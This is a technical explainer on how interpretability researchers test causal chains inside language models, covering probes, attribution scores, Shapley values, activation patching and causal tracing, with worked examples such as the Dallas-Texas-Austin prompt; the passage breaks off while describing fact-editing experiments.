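# Causal chains in explanations of model behaviour

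## What a causal chain claims about a model

In neural network research, a causal chain is an explanation of a model's output as a sequence of states, each causing the next. These explanations are part of interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs. They usually concern large language models, which take in text and score every possible next word or word fragment.

In a well-known example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku receives the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and continues with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model's computation has the same two steps. In its account, "Dallas" activates an internal state that stands for Texas, and this state, together with another that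 stands for "capital", raises the score of "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Alternatively, the model may have met similar sentences in training and stored "Austin" as their continuation, with no Texas in between. Both explanations predict the same answer, so the answer alone can't show which is right, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a shortcut of this kind operates alongside the two-step route. The claim that the model goes by way of Texas is therefore about the inside of the network. It means that some state in this run corresponds to Texas, that the state is there because the prompt mentions Dallas, and that the model would have favoured another answer with a different state in its place. Researchers can test the last part by replacing the state and running the model again. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, the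 model answered "Sacramento". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an identifiable middle step on 97 of 100 similar questions.

### From tokens to logits

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, as are most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called an embedding. From there on, every layer adds its own result to a running total, one total for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. If x₀ is the embedding at some position, then the stream at the end of the network is

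x_final = x₀ + (the sum of all attention outputs) + (the sum of all MLP outputs)

A last matrix turns x_final into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. (Real models also rescale the stream at several points, which this sum leaves out.)

The two kinds of output come from two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes, for position i, a set of weights A over the positions j that it can draw on. It then adds to the stream at i the vector

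h(x)ᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

Here W_V determines what the head picks up from each position, the attention weights determine how much each position contributes, and W_O determines the form in which the result enters the stream. In the Dallas prompt, the model predicts the next word from the stream at the final token, "is", and information about Dallas can reach that position only through attention heads. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer passes the stream at each position through a large collection of neurons and adds the output to the stream at that position, without moving information between positions.

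Single neurons make poor links in an explanation because most respond to many unrelated things. One proposed reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the network's activations that they can treat as representing one concept. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLP layers with 30 million features, and labelled features by looking at the texts that activate each one. The label "The Texas state" covers a group of these features. So the chain includes some interpretation before anyone makes a claim about causes.

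### A causal graph that researchers can alter

A model turns tokens into logits through arithmetic in a known order, which can be drawn as a graph with a node for each component's value and an arrow wherever one value is used to calculate another. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls neural networks complete causal graphs because the graph fully explains how any valid input becomes an output. Inside a single run of a network, there are none of the unmeasured variables that epidemiologists have to worry about.

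Researchers can also alter any node. An intervention sets an input or an internal state to a chosen value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, compare this with a drug trial. Researchers cannot observe how a patient who took drug A would have responded to drug B instead, so they have to compare averages over groups. With a model, they can run the same sentence with and without the intervention and compare the outputs directly.

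Vig and colleagues use gender bias as their worked example. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 percent and "she" about 22.4 percent, a ratio of roughly 0.14. When the researchers changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5 and 2.4 percent, and the ratio rose to about 13.1. That change is the total effect of the intervention on the output, but by itself it does not show which route the effect took through the network.

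To describe the route an effect takes, researchers use the idea of a mediator, a state that lies between a cause and its effect and carries some of the influence. Vig and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug acts on a disease directly, but it also gives patients headaches, which lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin, a mediator, acts on the disease too. A neuron or an attention head in a network can also be a mediator, since the input affects it and it affects the output. To measure how much of the effect passes through that component, researchers keep "nurse" in the sentence and set only the component to the value it would have had with "man". The resulting change in the output is the indirect effect.

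*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that the full graph of a model's computation is too large to interpret directly, so researchers have to keep a few important nodes or merge many into one. A causal chain such as Dallas → Texas → Austin is the result of a very severe selection of this kind. Nobody doubts that the network's arithmetic produced the answer, but researchers need evidence that these few states are the ones that mattered and that their labels fit.

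### Lewis's definition of a cause

The idea that a cause is whatever would have made a difference goes back at least to David Hume. The philosopher David Lewis made it precise in *Causation* (1973) by applying counterfactual dependence to events. An event e depends causally on a distinct event c if two conditions hold: if c occurred, e would occur, and if c did not occur, e would not occur. When both events happened, the first condition is automatically true, so only the second needs checking.

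Lewis judges what would have happened without c by considering the possible situations without c that depart least from the actual one. Normally these match actual events until just before c, and then differ. An intervention on a network creates a situation much like this by construction. If a researcher overwrites a state in layer 10, earlier layers keep their values and only later ones can change.

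Lewis calls a sequence of actual events a causal chain if each event depends on the one before, and he counts c as a cause of e if such a chain leads from c to e. He does not require e to depend on c directly, because an effect may not depend on its cause when there is a backup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, seeing this, holds back. If A had not taken aim, B would have fired and the dictator would still have died. His death therefore does not depend on A's taking aim, yet A's taking aim surely caused it. A causal chain connects the two through the bullet in flight. The bullet's flight depends on A's having taken aim, and the death depends on the bullet's flight, since by then B has already held back.

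The definition fits language models with two adjustments. Lewis wrote about events that either happen or do not, whereas a model produces probabilities. He later allowed for chance, so that e depends on c if, without c, the probability of e would have been much lower. A fall in the probability of "Austin" can then count as an effect even if "Austin" remains the most likely word. The second adjustment is to cover cases in which two processes both run to completion and either would have been enough. Lewis set these cases aside because he had no clear intuition about them, but people working on networks cannot, because a network with a two-step route and a shortcut may well be one.

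Philosophers have since found problems with every simple version of the theory, including Lewis's view that causation always carries over from link to link. In a network, each step in a chain can be causal without the first step causing the last. Still, interpretability research mostly works with his idea. Mueller notes that in the literature on causality, a mechanism is the causal chain from a cause to an effect. Researchers in "mechanistic interpretability", the usual name for attempts to reverse-engineer networks, do not always use the word in that sense, and Mueller would like them to. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) go further in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, arguing that anyone who says that a circuit computes a function or that a head mediates a behaviour has made a causal claim and needs causal evidence for it. This seems right, and it makes the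 choice of evidence important.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The explanation "The model reached Austin by way of Texas" combines three claims: that the model has an internal state representing Texas, that changing one state changes the next, and that the sequence accounts for the answer.

The claim of presence is the easiest to support. Researchers record activations on many prompts and train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property such as "the state is Texas" from the recordings. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations carry enough information to infer the property. That information may still have no effect on the output. Similarly, a barometer reading predicts a storm well but doesn't cause it, because a drop in air pressure both lowers the reading and brings the storm. Forcing the needle up would not prevent the storm.

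The same arrangement is easy to build in a network. Suppose that two units, a and b, both take the value 1 when the prompt names a city in Texas and 0 otherwise, and that the logit for "Austin" is 4a + 0b. On any set of prompts, b predicts the answer exactly as well as a, so no number of recordings from the unaltered network can show that only a affects the logit. But on the Dallas prompt, setting b to 0 leaves the logit at 4, while setting a to 0 lowers it to 0.

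Some features in real models resemble unit b. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, while the model judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They split the probe's most heavily weighted features into those to which the model's answer was also sensitive and those that mattered only to the probe, then removed each group. Removing the shared features changed 13 percent of answers with a set of 16 features and up to 27 percent with a larger set. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. The study is small, with one model and one main task, and the comparison favoured the shared features because they had been picked for their estimated influence on the answer. When the researchers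 chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent for the shared features against 8.5 percent for the probe-only features. The results still support the modest conclusion that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features the model uses.

A state can carry the correct answer even when the model answers incorrectly. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in 74 percent of the trials the model had answered incorrectly, compared with about 2 percent expected from guessing.

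Testing whether one step in a chain causes the next requires an intervention. The Dallas example has at least two links to test. For the first, researchers change the Dallas state and measure the effect on the Texas state. For the second, they change the Texas state and measure the effect on the score of "Austin". A positive result supports a narrower claim than it may seem to. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, they write, one may say that refusal is decodable there. If altering those activations changes how often the model refuses, one may say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. That is not yet enough to claim that this is the refusal mechanism, or that it will behave the same way on new kinds of prompt.

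People usually want the claim about the whole sequence. It requires the prompt's effect to pass through the middle state on its way to the output, and the omitted routes to contribute little. It also requires the labels to be right. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refuses a request because of an internal state that represents toxicity or one that represents something correlated with toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Either state would give a working chain on ordinary examples, and intervening on either would change the output. A harmless question about that group would distinguish them, because only the second state would lead the model to refuse.

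Researchers differ on how far interventions can settle such questions. Vig and colleagues stress that one can produce the model's output under any conceivable intervention. Joshi and colleagues hold that, without controlled supervision, claims about what a model would have done on a given prompt under an intervention nobody carried out remain largely unverifiable. These positions are closer than they look, because they concern different parts of the problem. Anyone with access to a network can overwrite a vector and rerun the prompt to see that vector's effect. The claim about Texas also requires showing that the new vector means "California" and nothing else, which is much harder.

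### Where a chain can run

The Dallas chain runs from the prompt to the next word within one pass through the network. Longer chains start in the training data, which gave the model its association between Texas and Austin. In principle, the intervention for these chains is to remove some documents and retrain the model. That is rarely affordable for a large model, so researchers often estimate the result instead, for example with influence functions, which trace behaviour back to particular training examples.

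A chain can also leave the network and come back, because a language model produces one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, those words may therefore be causes of the answer, and a researcher can test this by editing the text and letting the model continue. The answer may still have different causes from the ones the text describes. A model could write "Dallas is in Texas" and still get "Austin" from a stored association. When the model operates software, the last link is an action, such as running a command or sending a message, and an explanation of that action may have to include the training data, the prompt, the internal states and the written reasoning.

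## Attribution scores and probes

Some evidence about a causal chain comes from running a model without altering its internal states. From these runs, researchers mostly calculate the accuracy of probes or attribution scores, which estimate how much one input or component contributed to an output. A probe learns only from recorded activations, whereas most attribution scores also depend on the network's weights through its gradients.

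### Gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes very slightly. To get a score, researchers multiply the gradient by the distance between the input and a neutral baseline, often zero. This is "gradient times input":

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Here F is the output (such as the logit for "Austin"), xᵢ is the input's actual value, and x′ᵢ is its baseline value. The score estimates how much the output would fall if the input went back to its baseline, assuming the output keeps changing at the same rate.

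The estimate is exact for a simple enough network. With the earlier logit of 4a + 0b, the scores are 4 for a and 0 for b. The gradient can separate the two units, which recordings could not, because it depends on the weights. The formula also works for internal components. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a component's value on a second prompt as its baseline. Attribution patching uses the same approximation to estimate the results of activation patching.

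The assumption of a constant rate fails in most real networks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the score is also 0, even though setting x back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

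Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores for all inputs add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, a property called completeness. In practice the calculation takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. For text, the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros.

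Suppose a function with two inputs, F = min(x₁, x₂), is evaluated at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Everywhere on the line from the baseline to these values, x₁ is the smaller input, so the output follows x₁ alone. The average gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the scores are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 0 = 0. The score of 0 shows only that x₂ made no difference along this path. The output still depends on x₂, since setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

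Sundararajan and colleagues defend the method with axioms. They had found no experiment that could tell a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, so they listed properties that any good method should have and showed that integrated gradients has them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs are limited because each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Arora and colleagues also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, another of the axioms, can do no better than guessing at how a model responds to local changes.

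One of the axioms requires that two networks receive the same scores if they give the same output on every input. Suppose one network reaches "Austin" by way of Texas, another has stored the answer, and their outputs never differ. Integrated gradients would then give "Dallas" the same score in both. Input scores therefore cannot reveal the intermediate steps in a causal chain, so researchers have to calculate scores for internal states as well.

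### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, they treat the inputs as the members. Start with every input at its baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

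φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [F(S and i) − F(S)]

The sum runs over the n! orders of n inputs, and S is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order. With min(x₁, x₂) there are two orders. In each, switching the first input leaves the output at 0 and switching the second raises it to 1, so each input gets 1/2.

| Measure, for min(x₁, x₂) | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
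| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fall in output when only this input goes to 0 | 1 | 1 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring their own answer to the Shapley one here is somewhat subjective. The last row is closest to the usual test of whether one state causes another, and neither integrated gradients nor the Shapley value matches it for both inputs.

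Exact Shapley values become impractical to compute as the number of input features grows, so the popular SHAP tools usually rely on shortcuts or sampling. They also require the model's output on mixtures of real and baseline inputs, which may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

### What a probe's numbers mean

A linear probe calculates w·h + b, where h is the vector of recorded activations and the weights w and constant b are trained to predict a label. If a feature has a weight of 2 and an activation of 3, it adds 6 to the probe's score. This 6 is part of the probe's calculation, but the language model may not rely on the same features, as with the earlier truthfulness probe.

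Researchers who study individual features often use a simpler measure called selectivity, which compares a feature's average activation when a concept is present with its average when the concept is absent. Selectivity uses only recorded activations, so it has the same limitation as a probe.

### From scores to a chain

A list of scores has no arrows in it. One way to get a chain is to score the connections between variables instead of the variables themselves. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, do this with a method called DAG-SHAP, which extends Shapley values to the arrows of a causal graph. (A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a set of arrows that never loop back.)

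In one of their examples, X₁ affects X₂, and both affect the output, which is the larger of the two. X₂ equals X₁ plus a part of its own. In the case to be explained X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 2, so X₂'s own part is 1 and the output is 2. DAG-SHAP starts with everything at baseline and switches on one arrow at a time, so that the variable at its head receives the actual value of the variable at its tail. An arrow into X₂ has to come before an arrow out of it, which leaves three orders. With a baseline of 0 throughout, the output rises by these amounts as each arrow comes on:

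| Order | X₁→X₂ | X₁→output | X₂→output |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁→X₂, X₁→output, X₂→output | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁→X₂, X₂→output, X₁→output | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁→output, X₁→X₂, X₂→output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

A variable's credit is the sum over its outgoing arrows, so X₁ and X₂ get 1 each. Switching whole variables, in either order, would give X₁ only 0.5 and X₂ 1.5, because X₂ would take credit for what it had received from X₁. (Sun and colleagues print 1.5 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂ under their method. Those figures combine a starting output of 0 with random averages for the variables not yet set.)

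On a census dataset, DAG-SHAP's scores for a neural network that predicts income differed from a benchmark by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.21 for the next best method. The researchers built the benchmark by splitting variables into copies and applying another Shapley method to them, so the result mainly shows how closely the scores follow one definition of fair credit.

More importantly, DAG-SHAP divides credit among the arrows of a graph that the researcher supplies, and it would still return numbers if one of those arrows pointed the wrong way. The graph's variables are also inputs such as age and occupation, about which people have prior knowledge. In the Dallas example, however, the dispute is about whether there is an arrow from Dallas to Texas inside the model.

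### Sentiment in a random network

A basic check on any of these methods is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs.

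The equivalent for language models used BERT, an older Google model, with random weights in place of its trained ones. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews on IMDb and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the review's sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the usual 5 percent level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy on sentences it had not been trained on.

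The correlations are a statistical accident. At the 5 percent level, about one in twenty tests on pure noise comes out significant, so 200 such tests would produce about ten false discoveries. A multiple-comparison correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows, removes them.

A probe for sentiment can be accurate even on a random network, because random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, and a classifier can still pick up traces of words like "awful". It is therefore wrong to infer from the probe's accuracy that the network computes sentiment. The right comparison is with other random networks, and the researchers ran it on 1,000 sentences, with probes on the trained BERT and on 100 random versions. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random versions, although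 the later layers came closer to being so.

This result shows that the probe's accuracy was not evidence that the trained BERT represents sentiment, though the model may still do so. Other properties passed the same test. Probes did better on trained models than on random networks for parts of speech in the middle layers of BERT, and for the coordinates of places in the final layers of Pythia-160m, another small language model. Passing the test shows that a probe has detected something the model gained from training, but not whether the model uses it.

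### Scores compared with interventions

The more direct check is to change the components with high scores and see whether the output changes accordingly. Two 2026 studies did this in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

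Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, describes a five-stage procedure for testing features and applies it to sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary". He trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on layer 9, using 2,000 prompts, and picked the ten features that best distinguished a name as the answer from the same name as the distractor. Then he removed each feature and measured, in logits, how far the correct name's lead over the other name fell.

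The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer, and removing it caused a drop of 0.34 logits. For "Jane" the ratio was only 19, but the drop was 1.16. Over all ten features, selectivity and causal effect had a correlation of −0.56. This is weak evidence for an inverse relationship, because ten unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least this far from zero slightly less than 10% of the time. The effects are also unstable. In a later test in the same study, removing the Sid feature from ordinary prompts caused a drop of 0.85 logits. The results still show that the most selective feature need not be the most important one.

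Munigety also reports results that are harder to attribute to noise. When he removed 15 of the selective features at once, the model still answered 98.4 percent of prompts correctly, so it had other ways of getting the answer. When he reworded the sentences, all ten features still responded strongly to their names, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, a change he could not have detected from the activations alone.

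The second study, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026), tested attribution scores themselves. Xie and Al-Moubayed used an existing autoencoder with 32,768 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from the features whether a film-review sentence was positive. They scored each feature's contribution to a probe's answer, averaged over 2,000 sentences. Next, they raised the activation of each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful".

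If the scores tracked causes, the features with the largest scores would have had the largest effects. The rank correlation between SHAP scores and effect sizes was 0.26 with the linear probe and 0.28 with the neural one, and both correlations remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. SHAP scores did not predict the direction of the effects (−0.05 and −0.16, neither significant). With the neural probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another more closely, at 0.42 to 0.80, than SHAP agreed with the effects. Agreement between these methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right, because they share a probe and much of their mathematics.

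Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change the sentiment at known places. When they added a positive or negative clause, the scores had an AUROC of 0.79 for identifying the features whose activations had changed, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the AUROC was 0.52.

The scores explained a probe's answer, whereas the interventions measured GPT-2's own output, and some of the mismatch must come from that difference. Gradients taken through GPT-2 itself might have done better. But researchers do use probes to draw conclusions about the underlying model, and the comparison is a fair test of that practice. It covers only one small model, one layer and one task.

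### Choosing what to test

The main argument for attribution scores is that they take less computation than interventions. Arora and colleagues explain that an intervention requires a separate run of the model for each component, while gradients give a score for every component in a single backward pass. For 32,768 features, that means one backward pass per prompt instead of 32,768 runs. Testing every combination of n components would take 2ⁿ runs, or more than a million for 20 components.

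In some settings the scores also closely approximate the effects of changing the inputs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) reports that gradient scores correlated strongly with the effects of changing each input by one standard deviation, on both linear and nonlinear data, with a closer match on the linear data. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found a weaker match between integrated gradients and ablation when the comparison included every token of a model's written reasoning.

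These results support using scores to choose candidates for experiments, as *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) does. Its researchers added small sets of trained weights to a model and ranked the weight matrices by attribution score on one task. They then kept only the highest-ranked matrices, set the rest to zero and measured the model's behaviour on a different task. They state that the scores are meant to approximate interventions and "are not themselves causal".

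Missed components are a bigger problem for this approach than false alarms. An experiment will show that a high-scoring component has no effect, but nobody will test an important component that scored zero because its gradient happened to be flat. Arora and colleagues reduce this risk by learning the ranking directly from interventions, and on a standard benchmark their rankings beat both gradient times input and integrated gradients. Another precaution, which takes less work, is to test some randomly chosen low-scoring components alongside the promising ones.

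## Activation patching of single components

Once attribution scores have identified a promising component, researchers can test it by changing its activation and running the model again. They usually do this with activation patching, which replaces the activation with the same component's activation on a different prompt. Variants of the technique go by several names, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

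### Three runs and one replacement

The experiment needs two prompts that differ in one fact and have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up. A common pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted prompt). The researcher then does the following:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
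3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one. Everything after that component is calculated from the new value.

The output measure is usually the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". In an invented example, the difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, because this model has learned little about the Colosseum. Patching one attention head raises it from 0 to 3. The results are:

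- total effect of changing the prompt: 4 − 0 = 4
- indirect effect through the head: 3 − 0 = 3
- fraction recovered: 3/4 = 0.75

In general,

fraction recovered = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the whole difference.

The fractions recovered by patching each step of a single chain can add up to far more than 1, so the head's 0.75 does not limit the other components to sharing the remaining 0.25. If the head passes its information to a neuron and the neuron passes it to the output, patching the neuron may also recover 0.75 or more.

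Researchers can also measure the direct effect, which bypasses the head. They run the clean prompt while holding the head at its corrupted value. If the logit difference is then 1.5, the direct effect is 1.5, and the two effects add up to 4.5 instead of 4. They would add up to exactly 4 in a linear network, but real networks are not linear.

The head's activation differs between the two runs only because the prompts differ, so a large indirect effect is evidence for a route from the prompt through the head to the answer. It does not show which other components lie on that route or what the activation represents.

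### Gender bias and stored facts

Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues applied to gender bias in both neurons and attention heads. To test the heads, they took sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and gave one head at a time the attention weights from the changed sentence. In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Replacing the attention weights of ten heads matched the effect of replacing those of all 144. The effects were not concentrated in this way in a network with random weights.

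The heads also acted mostly independently. The effect of replacing all of them together differed from the sum of their separate effects by 0.7 to 11.3 percent. The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect too, which surprised the researchers.

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a variant called causal tracing to look for stored facts. They corrupted the original prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, instead of using a second prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The Space Needle is in the city of", where noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the clean activations at one token, usually in several neighbouring layers at once, and measures how much of the probability returns. Meng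 and colleagues found large effects in the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and proposed that the model recalls the fact there.

### The replacement value

An indirect effect depends on the value a researcher puts in as well as on the component. The formula that Mueller and colleagues give makes this explicit:

IE = m(z = z₁) − m(z = z₂)

Here m is the output measure, z₁ is the component's natural value and z₂ is the replacement. Zero ablation sets z₂ to 0, mean ablation sets it to the component's average over many prompts, and resample ablation sets it to the component's value in a run on another prompt.

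The choice of replacement value can lead to opposite conclusions. If a component outputs 10 on every prompt and later layers depend on this constant, zero ablation would ruin the answer "Paris" and make the component look essential to recalling it, although the component carries no information about the Eiffel Tower. Mean ablation would change nothing. But the mean can be a value the component never produces. If a component outputs 5 for French landmarks and −5 for Italian ones, the average is 0. Using a value from another prompt avoids this problem, because the component does produce that value.

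The second prompt also determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that deal with the language. A component with the same activation on both prompts will not show up. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not reveal a component that only signals that the answer should be a country.

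Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found the same dependence in GPT-2 small. They used the same kind of sentence as Munigety, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the answer to the output. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they corrupted the second "John", but found all three with almost every method when they corrupted the first two names.

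Zhang and Nanda also rechecked causal tracing on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When they added noise to the subject, the effects peaked clearly around MLP layer 16. When they swapped the subject for a similar one, the peak was barely visible, and across settings the noise peaks were two to five times as high. Restoring several layers together exaggerated the peak further, to between 1.4 and 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The apparent concentration of facts in a few layers was therefore partly a product of the method, though Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, the swapped prompts gave the sharper peak.

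### Sufficiency and necessity

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the answer. Zero and mean ablation in a clean run also test necessity.

The two tests can disagree about the same component. The table shows what happens to component A when the answer depends on A and another component, B:

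| The answer requires | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No change | Answer lost |
| Either A or B | Answer restored | No change |

In the top row, restoring A does not recover the answer because B is still corrupted. In the bottom row, corrupting A does not remove the answer because B can produce it by itself, as happens with redundant causes.

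Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. Denoising, which tests for sufficiency, identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output isn't enough because "Peace" is still missing, whereas the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution. A researcher who used only denoising would therefore leave the head out of the chain.

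This makes a negative result easy to misread. *PatchLens* (2026), which describes patching for people outside the field, correctly states that a finding of sufficiency applies only in the context of the patched prompt. But it also states that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The Nobel head is a counterexample, because it carries necessary information and restoring it still doesn't change the output.

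A positive result also needs a control, because an arbitrary change may have a similar effect. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, included one in a related experiment on Gemma-2-9B. They picked out features that were active when the model solved mathematics problems in English but absent when it failed the same problems in another language, then strengthened those features while it worked in the other language. In Korean, accuracy rose from 49.2 to 52.4 percent, whereas strengthening random features lowered it to 46.8 percent. In Vietnamese, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 51.8 percent, but strengthening random features raised it to 52.3 percent, so the Vietnamese gain is not evidence that the chosen features had a special role.

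### The output measure

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over probability, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. Components add their results to the residual stream, so a component's contribution to a logit difference is roughly the same whatever the other components add, while its contribution to a probability depends on what they add. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the correct one from 27 to 73 percent, but raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent. Accuracy is even less informative for this purpose, because it changes only when the top answer does.

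Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with swapped names, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one head known to suppress the correct name lowered it by 0.022, too little to pass their detection threshold, but they did detect the head when they used the logit difference.

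The logit difference can also count damage to the model as recovery. Suppose now that the model is as sure of "Rome" for the Colosseum as it is of "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower, so the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A patch that damages the model until it favours neither city brings the difference to 0, which counts as (0 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 50 percent recovered. Checking the two logits separately guards against this, since a real recovery should raise the logit for "Paris", not just lower the one for "Rome".

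### Locating a fact and editing it

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues followed this reasoning in designing ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by editing a single MLP layer. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they chose layer 6 as the default based on average tracing results.

Hase and colleagues tested the reasoning on individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and measured the tracing effect at different layers. They then used ROME at each of nine layers to replace the correct answer with a false one, and scored each edit by

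(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

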